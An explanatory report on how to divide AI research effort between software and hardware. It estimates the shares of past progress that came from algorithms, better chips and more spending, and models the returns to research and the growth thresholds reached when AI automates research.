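# How to divide research effort between AI software and hardware

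## What is being divided, and who decides

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on both software and hardware. Software research covers training methods, model designs, data and ways of using a trained model. Hardware research covers the chips that do the calculations and, for AI systems that act in the physical world, their robots and other devices. Research effort is the people, money and computing time used to find improvements. It is scarce in both fields, so anyone who controls some of it has to choose where it goes. The choice is hard because models change faster than chips and factories, and because software researchers need chips to test their ideas.

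A computer engineer might have two job offers. One company wants help designing a chip that runs today's language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The other wants new training methods for models that won't be released for a year or two. The chip job resembles work on Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI (2026) announced in June with the chip company Broadcom. Design work began in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). By August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems on three public models. OpenAI meant the chip for "modern and future language models", but engineers still have to write new low-level programs for each new family of models.

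An engineer who takes the chip job may help make billions of answers cheaper, or may spend two years on a chip suited to models that are no longer used by the time it is finished. The new training method might improve every later model, or another team might publish a better one within months.

### How a model is trained and then run

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called parameters, which are set during training. Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model predicts badly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

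Post-training then refines the raw model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The model reads the user's prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inference used to be only a cost of serving customers, but it is now also a source of progress, because models solve harder problems when they can work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing part of recent improvement to post-training and this extra work during inference.

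Compute is the common measure for all of this. For dividing a budget, it is most useful to define compute as the number of arithmetic operations performed, though people sometimes use the word for the chips themselves or their speed. The research group EleutherAI gives the standard rule for training as C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to pass the token through the network and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

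Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running it takes only the two operations per parameter per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting those needed to read the prompt. Training this model takes as much compute as 30 billion such answers. If 100 million users each ask ten questions a day, they receive that many answers in a month.

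Training and running a model also strain different parts of a chip. *How to Think About TPUs*, in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that Google's AI chip, the TPU, is essentially a core that multiplies large grids of numbers, attached to a stack of fast memory. During training, the chip processes many tokens together and can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory, so the speed of the arithmetic sets the limit. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. How To Scale Your Model notes that the delay can't be shorter than the time this takes.

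The two limits can be far apart. Suppose that each of the 100 billion parameters takes up one byte, and that a chip can fetch 4 trillion bytes and do 1,000 trillion operations a second. To produce one user's next token, the chip spends 25 milliseconds fetching and 0.2 milliseconds calculating, so doubling its arithmetic speed would barely help. When many users are served together, each fetch is shared among them, which makes each answer cheaper. But users also care how quickly their own answer appears, a concern with no counterpart in training. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* points out that many optimisations improve either cost or speed but worsen the other. Large models also run across several chips, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* counts the time for sending data between chips separately.

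These differences are why a company might build a specialised chip, which gains speed or saves energy by not supporting other kinds of program or model. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the startup Etched, which investors value at $10.3 billion, builds chips only for running models. OpenAI did not design its Jalapeño chip for training new models either, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and on other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

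### Four kinds of work

"Hardware" is too broad a category for deciding how to divide research effort. Designing chips, building chip factories and building robot hands are very different jobs, and they produce results at different times. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay about how AI might speed up its own development, offers a division that also works well here.

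This division counts every source of AI progress except more or better chips as software research. Chip technology is the quality of the chips, meaning how much computing one chip does per dollar or per unit of energy. People at Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits, improve it. Chip production is the number of chips made, which depends on factories, materials and money. The delay before a result feeds back into better AI is shortest for software research, longer for chip technology and longest for chip production, ranging from months for a new model to years for a new factory.

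Bodies and devices belong in a separate category from chips, because improving them changes what a model can sense and do but does not make computing cheaper. The category includes robots, with their sensors and motors, and consumer products. McKinney's *The AI Hardware Bet* describes Apple as renting Google's model for its assistant Siri while keeping the device, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as building a device with the designer Jony Ive. Robots are also connected to chip production, since Forethought expects that fully automating it will require advanced robots, and regards robotics as a relatively slow area of AI.

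Some research involves both software and hardware. OpenAI used AI to rewrite parts of the code that runs one of its models on the Jalapeño chip, and found those parts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had written. This counts as software research because the chip did not change, even though only someone who knows the chip well could direct it. Work on a model that controls a robot arm is also software research, although the arm itself is hardware. An engineer with hardware skills can therefore do software research without changing jobs.

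### What a field has contributed and what one more person adds

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, argued at an MIT Technology Review conference that hardware had enabled the deep learning revolution. Many of the algorithms in use date from the 1980s, and researchers began training on large labelled datasets in the early 2000s, but deep learning took off only in the early 2010s, when researchers adopted graphics chips.

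That may well be right, but it doesn't settle which job the engineer should take. Trained models require both chips and training algorithms, but one more person may add little even to an indispensable field.

The engineer needs to know each field's marginal contribution, which is the progress that one more researcher would add now. The field with the higher average contribution, its total progress divided by its number of researchers, can have the lower marginal one. Suppose software research and chip technology each employ 2,000 people. Software research produces 100 units of progress a year and chip technology 60, so the averages are 0.05 and 0.03 units per person. If the software researchers already share too little compute, a newcomer would mostly wait for it and add only 0.005 units a year, while a newcomer in chip technology might add 0.01. The next researcher would then add twice as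 much in chip technology, despite its lower average. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if compute were plentiful and the chip industry crowded. Measured shares of past progress are only a starting point for estimating marginal contributions.

One more person adds proportionally more to a small field. In *AI hardware*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counted the equivalent of about 10 to 20 full-time staff working in mid-2023 on the governance of computing power to reduce catastrophic risk, excluding those who forecast AI progress. One more person would have raised that effort by 5 to 10 percent, regardless of what the field had achieved by then. One more engineer at a large chip company would increase its workforce by a much smaller percentage, but might still be very productive.

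The marginal contribution also depends on how much is being moved. When a laboratory moves a billion dollars, the last million will usually buy less than the first. A single engineer's choice is small enough that the engineer can treat the marginal contribution as fixed.

### Three deciders

An individual choosing a career decides only how to spend their own working decades. They do not set their team's compute budget or their company's plans, and they cannot easily tell whether the employer would have hired someone just as good. 80,000 Hours considers hardware a top option for people who already have the expertise, but is unsure about it for those starting from nothing, and notes that industry jobs typically require a degree in computer engineering. Its advice is for readers who want to reduce the risks of AI, and it lists cheaper or better chips among the possible harms because they could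 speed AI up. Someone who wants more capable AI soon would rate the same job quite differently, so people have to decide on their aim before they can compare jobs.

A laboratory can redirect much more. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on running models and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. It calls the estimate somewhat speculative because the figures rest on press reports. Research compute was also a large part of expenses at two Chinese developers whose stock market listings required detailed accounts, at 45 percent for MiniMax and 59 percent for Z.ai. Epoch AI finds that the final training runs of released models take a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which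 ideas work. This experimental compute is the part of the budget that a research director can most easily redirect to a different question.

Much of the rest is hard to shift. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Chips that are serving customers are not available for experiments. The same filing lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A laboratory can hire chip designers, as OpenAI did, but it does not control how many chips the factories make, and other customers buy them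 too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

A $20 million grant from a public or charitable funder would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's research compute in 2025, so adding to what laboratories already buy is a poor use of the money. It goes further on work that has no paying customer yet, such as public measurements, unusual chip designs or the training of engineers. A government can also change the rules, and Bengio and colleagues single out pre-training as particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute and data. A charity cannot change the rules, and neither kind of funder decides what researchers at a private laboratory try next.

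### The two cases and the questions between them

The case for working on future capability levels (what coming generations of models will be able to do) is that models are improving quickly, so hardware fitted to today's models may be outdated when it arrives. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, 2026) finds fast improvement in the abilities that AI research needs. Better models can also help design the next hardware, as OpenAI's models did with Jalapeño.

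The case for hardware is that every experiment, training run and answer needs a chip. A better chip helps every model that can run on it, including models nobody has thought of yet. Dally warned that without more capable hardware, progress in AI would "really slow down". A robot's body also limits what it can do.

To choose between these cases, or to split effort between them, a decider has to answer the following questions:

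1. How much of the progress so far came from software, and how much from hardware?
2. What would more research add in each field now?
3. Do people or compute limit software research?
4. When would the results arrive, and which work could wait for later AI systems to do it faster?
5. How closely should a chip fit today's models?
6. Where a robot falls short, does the fault lie in its body or its software?
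7. Would moving people from one field to another change the pace, or would others fill the gap?
8. What division of effort do the answers add up to, and how much confidence does it deserve?

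## Measuring what software and hardware have contributed so far

Better training methods and more chips can both produce a better model, but comparing their contributions requires a common unit. Researchers mostly use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement without the new method. If the old method needs 3 × 10²³ operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10²³, the new method's gain is 3. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level, has therefore tripled.

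The gain from a new training method may differ between small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to perform as well as the old method does with C operations. If f(C) is 2 at every size, the new method halves the operations needed for a student's run and for Google's. If f(C) rises with C, the method helps developers with the most compute most, and a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing the size of run it applies to.

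### One year of progress, split three ways

Suppose that in one year algorithmic efficiency triples, the compute used to train leading models grows 4.5 times, and chip price-performance (the computing work a dollar buys) improves 1.3 times. The gains from algorithms and compute multiply, so matching the year's best model with last year's methods would take 13.5 times last year's compute.

Subtraction can't divide that 13.5 into shares because the result depends on which factor is counted first. If algorithms come first, they raise the total from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 12.5 units gained, or 16 percent. If compute comes first, algorithms raise the total from 4.5 to 13.5, which is 9 units, or 72 percent. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition, and in base 2 they count doublings. Tripling is 1.58 doublings and growth of 4.5 times is 2.17, whichever comes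 first, for a total of 3.75.

Of the 2.17 doublings from compute, 0.38 come from a 1.3-fold increase in the compute a dollar buys, and the other 1.79 come from buying more chips or running them longer. Overall, about 42 percent of the year's progress comes from software, 10 percent from better chips and 48 percent from more chips or longer runs.

So most of the growth in compute comes from spending. A company that rents twice as many chips doubles its compute even if the chips are no better. Crediting hardware research with the last two shares combined, 58 percent, would overstate its contribution nearly sixfold.

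The 10 percent leaves out some of what hardware engineers achieve. Cheaper chips lead companies to buy more of them, and better manufacturing methods let factories fill orders that would otherwise wait. But increased spending matters more. If AI companies had not raised their budgets, a yearly improvement of 1.3 times would have given them 1.3 times the compute, not 4.5 times.

These growth rates are round numbers close to published estimates. Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3 times a year since 2010, and Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1. For chips, they take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement in ten years, or about 1.4 times a year. Using 1.4 instead of 1.3 would raise the share attributed to better chips from 10 to 13 percent.

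The compute figures are less reliable than they look. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. When a developer doesn't report compute, Epoch AI estimates it from details such as the number of chips and how long they ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The database also counts every operation equally, whether the chip uses long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, so when chips get faster by using shorter numbers, recorded compute rises even if each operation is worth a little less.

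### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They compared hundreds of past language models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That means efficiency doubled roughly every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.83 each year. They also estimated that raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four. On that scale, software would account for 38 percent of the total, close to the share in the example.

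The effects of software and hardware are hard to separate by comparing past models, because the developers with the most compute also tend to use the newest methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain from software by about a factor of ten. Software's share over the period would then be closer to a third.

Later estimates vary much more, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The lowest is for small-scale pre-training. The paper gives 2.5 as the matching figure for the largest runs, though Gundlach and colleagues' own text gives about 2.1. The estimates of 3.5 and 10 times cover the whole process of making a model, including post-training, so part of the disagreement is about what to count. As a simple check, Cunningham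 and colleagues calculate that the compute needed to match the pre-training performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, and all these rates depend on compute figures.

Prices offer a way around that problem, since companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. For a given score, the price at the frontier fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall came from competition and part from cheaper hardware. The paper removed the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much above cost. It removed the effect of cheaper hardware by dividing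 by the fall in hardware prices. After both adjustments, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

The agreement with Ho and colleagues' rate is encouraging, but their rate measures the compute it takes to train a model, while the rate in *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running one. The paper also reports that running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are larger and do more reasoning before answering. About half of the measured progress on the science test came with higher spending per run.

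The shares depend heavily on which rate one believes:

| Yearly growth | Software | Better chips | More chips or longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1.5×, compute 4.5× | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| Algorithms 3×, compute 4.5× | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Algorithms 10×, compute 4.5× | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Algorithms 3×, compute 2.5× | 55% | 13% | 32% |

All four rows assume the same 1.3-fold improvement in chips. The top row slightly understates software's share because it pairs an estimate for small runs with the compute growth of large ones. The share from better chips stays between 7 and 14 percent, while software's share nearly triples from the lowest rate to the highest.

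### Gains that appear only in large runs

A yearly rate doesn't show which inventions produced the improvement. To identify them, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same score. They used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and varied its activation functions (which determine how strongly each unit responds), its method of marking word order, the rescaling of signals between layers, the schedule for the size of each training step, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

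Most of the changes produced less than a twofold gain, and the schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. The product of the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older design with the Transformer, is 21.7 times, but the changes combined produced a gain of only 7.9 times.

The team then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested. These were about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times for better training data and 1.6 times for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 times is about 290 times larger.

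Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training two kinds of model at different sizes. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while the Transformer compares tokens with one another directly. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When the team removed the main improvements made since 2017, the Transformer still gained from extra compute at almost the same rate, which suggests that those improvements help small and large runs about equally.

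A second change that favours large runs is in how developers split compute between parameters and training data. By the rule C ≈ 6PD, a bigger budget allows more of either. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute in a small run and more in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer advice using formulas, without training models to test it.

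They then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total.

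That is 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct. Measured against Ho and colleagues' total, which is 6.5 times larger, the same two changes would supply about 72 percent. The 352 figure also depends on extrapolating a curve from very small models to a run far larger than any the team trained. When the team made the difference between the two curves up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the two changes still supplied most of the gain. Only a much larger error would overturn the result, although nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs the way developers have tuned Transformers.

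In the three-way split, the software share therefore depends partly on the spending share. A laboratory that had stayed at 2012 budgets would have gained much less from the same published ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they attribute to hardware. A university group working at that scale might have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

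Most software progress would not necessarily have disappeared if compute had stopped growing. Researchers could see budgets rising and may therefore have looked for methods that work well in large runs. With flat budgets, they might have looked for methods that save compute in small runs and found more of them. This possibility makes the 88 percent a less reliable guide to what compute growth made possible, but nobody has measured how much they would have found, so there is no other number to replace it. The Transformer, at least, would have been worth adopting without later growth in compute. At 2017 budgets, a modern version is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM.

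Measuring less often can also inflate the gains credited to software. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts provides a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain in a run of 10²⁵. An analyst who measures the gain years after the discovery credits the algorithm with the full 4-fold gain, most of which came from bigger runs. A company that compares each year's methods with the previous year's makes a much smaller mistake. In another invented example from the paper, an apparent yearly gain of about 3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when both sets of methods get the same compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure in roughly this way, so their internal rates would need little correction. The 22,000-fold estimate spans eleven years, so the problem could inflate it much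 more.

Training data may be the largest gap in Gundlach and colleagues' account, since they ran no experiments on it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested its contribution directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The gain from data is four times what Gundlach and colleagues had allowed, so their total gain of 76-fold for small runs may be too low. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, which they say makes the results noisier. Still, the results matter for anyone planning to put more people into software research, because cleaning and selecting text may have contributed more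 than better model designs, at least in runs of that size.

### Chip sales and Anthropic's disclosure

Compute has recently grown more slowly than in the worked example. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. One supplier can noticeably change this figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom helped raise it by doubling, in a single quarter, the computing power it shipped in Google's TPU chips. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

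Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers give each run a larger fraction of the chips or more time, and neither can continue for long. The table's last row gives the shares if growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year. Most of that growth would still come from spending, and a little under 30 percent would come from better chips.

Chip technology looks more important for running models than for training them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity to do arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The gap arose largely because newer chips are better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, which fits with inference straining memory more than arithmetic. Counting only operations misses more than a third of the growth in capacity to run agents, measured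 in logarithms, so the 10 percent for better chips in the training example is probably too low for inference.

Anthropic's figures instead suggest a larger role for software. In the December 2026 post on pacing, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest estimate for any model.

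Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar case on the same day and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's count includes post-training. A reply there points out that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute.

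If outsiders had overestimated every year's compute by the same factor, neither the growth rates nor the split would change. Anthropic's disclosure matters if the overestimates have grown over time, which is plausible now that laboratories keep their training budgets secret. Suppose that total progress was 13.5 times in a year but compute only doubled. Algorithms would then have improved by 6.75 times, and software's share would be 73 percent instead of 42. However, Anthropic has given only a ceiling for most of one year's models, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. Its figures make a software share above 42 percent more likely for Anthropic itself, but they don't show how far above.

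The post also shows how much a measure based on pre-training can miss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training results, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes compute as well as ideas, so not all of it can count as software progress.

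### How people misread the shares

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms, well above the 42 percent in the worked example. A higher assumed rate of progress for algorithms, a lower one for compute or a broader definition of software could each explain the difference, so the two figures may not conflict. Such figures are often quoted without their assumptions, so it is worth checking the rates behind them before repeating them.

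Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Some of such a drop can come from sellers accepting lower profits rather than from research. A price drop measures software progress only if the analyst has removed the effects of competition and hardware, as *The Price of Progress* tries to do.

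Software work can also be counted as progress in compute. As chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them, engineers have to keep rewriting code just to keep the chips from sitting idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that an outsider who sees a company train bigger models while using the same percentage of its chips' top speed as last year will conclude that all the progress came from compute. Without the engineers' work, the company would have got less out of the same chips. Comparing the chips bought with the useful operations performed would reveal some of that work.

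Measured efficiency gains also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2 times. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second shows what a laboratory that already uses Transformers can expect to gain.

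Some percentages are shares of an acceleration in research, not of the progress itself. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share of the same acceleration to below 50 percent, because the 80 percent estimate credited AI with at least 30 percentage points that belong to compute.

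## Estimating what more research would add in each field

How much one more researcher would add now depends on how quickly the easy ideas are running out, and the rate may differ between software and chips. Economists study this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that researchers have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware, crops and medicine.

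### How fast ideas get harder to find

The simplest version of the Jones equation is g = S / A^β, leaving out a constant that only sets the units. A is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency or the amount of computing a dollar buys. S is research effort, and g is the rate at which A grows. As A rises, the same effort brings slower growth, and β measures how strong this effect is. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep A growing at the same rate forever.

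Each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. That is twice as much if β is 1, and 1.15 times as much if β is 0.2. The eleventh doubling therefore takes 1,024 times as much research as the first when β is 1, and four times as much when β is 0.2.

The equation also implies that A^β rises in proportion to all the research ever put into the technology. When that total doubles, the level of technology, A, therefore doubles 1/β times, where 1/β is the returns to research.

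*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. With these values, doubling all the research ever done in each area would double software technology once, double chip technology five times, and raise productivity across the economy by about 25 percent.

### Where the three figures come from

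The figure for chips comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, that number grew by 6.8 percent a year, while transistor counts grew by a steady 35 percent a year. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

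Chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their β is low because research effort grew far less than transistor counts did. Over those 43 years, effort rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million times. Corn yields, by comparison, had a β of 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research fell so fast because demand for better chips kept attracting more researchers.

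The same method produced the figure for the whole economy, which was 3.4 in the 2017 version and 3.1 in the published one. The support for it is weak, because when Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so closely that 66 years of data contain only about as much information on their separate effects as three independent years would. But the choice between software and chips barely depends on this figure.

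For software, Erdil and colleagues estimated returns in several fields. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, and progress by how fast efficiency had doubled:

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
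| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges are so wide because each row uses a single average rate of progress. The team found returns of 0.8 for a chess program with much better records.

None of these is a language model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers computer vision the most relevant of them, and mentions a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggesting that returns for language models are at least as high. Forethought also adjusts for things that efficiency leaves out, raising the estimate for new abilities and lowering it for limited experimental compute. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an adjusted estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.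 A β of 1, and so returns of 1, is a reasonable round number near the middle of these estimates, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### When AI does part of the research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues made these estimates to find out how much research AI would have to do before growth became explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Their condition for explosive growth also shows how to compare work in the two fields.

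Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the research tasks in a field. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour. When that supply doubles, research effort in the field rises by f doublings, and the technology eventually gains f/β doublings. Adding the values of f/β for software and chips gives the number of further doublings of AI labour that each doubling leads to. If this number is above 1, growth speeds up.

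Each automated task adds 1/β to this sum, which is 1 in software and 5 in chips, so automating one task in chip design counts as much as automating five in software. If AI worked only on chips, growth would become explosive once AI did 20 percent of chip research, since 0.20 × 5 = 1. If AI did the same fraction of research in both fields, the threshold would be 17 percent, since 0.17 × (1 + 5) is about 1. The threshold is lowest, at 13 percent, when automation also spreads through the rest of the economy, because higher output then pays for more research and more chips.

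With a β of 1, automating all software research brings the sum to exactly 1, just short of what is needed for a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite. A little automation elsewhere then makes a large difference. With 5 percent automation in other fields, software and chips alone bring the sum to 1.25, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

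All this favours building AI tools for chip designers, as long as a chip task is less than five times as hard to automate as a software task. That condition may not hold, since Forethought expects chip research to be automated later. Experts pass much of the knowledge directly to apprentices, so it never enters the training data, and many experiments have to be done physically.

### Adding one percent to each field

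The thresholds concern AI labour, but the same values of β also give an estimate of what a little more human effort would achieve. In the following calculation, which is original to this report, software research and chip technology each get 1 percent more effort from today onward. Without that extra effort, software would keep improving by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.3, as in the earlier worked example.

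After t years, the extra effort has raised the technology above the level it would otherwise have reached by

(1/β)(1 − e^(−βgt)) percent,

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 1.10 for software and 0.26 for chips. The second bracket is the fraction of all research ever done that dates from after the start. Only that fraction gets the extra 1 percent. In software, total research has to triple in a year for efficiency to triple, so after one year two-thirds of all software research is new. The extra effort has then raised the total by 0.67 percent, and efficiency by the same amount. In chips, only about 5 percent of the research is new after a year, so the total is up by just 0.05 percent. Returns of 5 turn that into a gain of 0.26 percent.

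| Years of extra effort | Gain in software | Gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.89% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 2.04% |
| 20 | 1.00% | 3.25% |

The gain from software has nearly reached its limit of 1 percent by the fourth year. The gain from chips overtakes it at about 4.2 years and keeps growing for decades towards a limit of 5 percent. The two columns are comparable because a 1 percent gain in either technology lets a laboratory do about 1 percent more with the same money.

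Chips take longer to catch up with software if a decision-maker counts the gains over the whole period, and not just the gain at the end. The cumulative gains become equal after nearly eight years. Any delay before a better chip reaches users pushes back both this date and the date when chips overtake software on the end-of-period measure. With a two-year delay, the second date would come only after about six years.

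The calculation doesn't depend much on whether research effort keeps growing. If effort stayed flat in both fields, apart from the extra 1 percent, progress would slow in both, and chips would overtake software after 3.6 years instead of 4.2.

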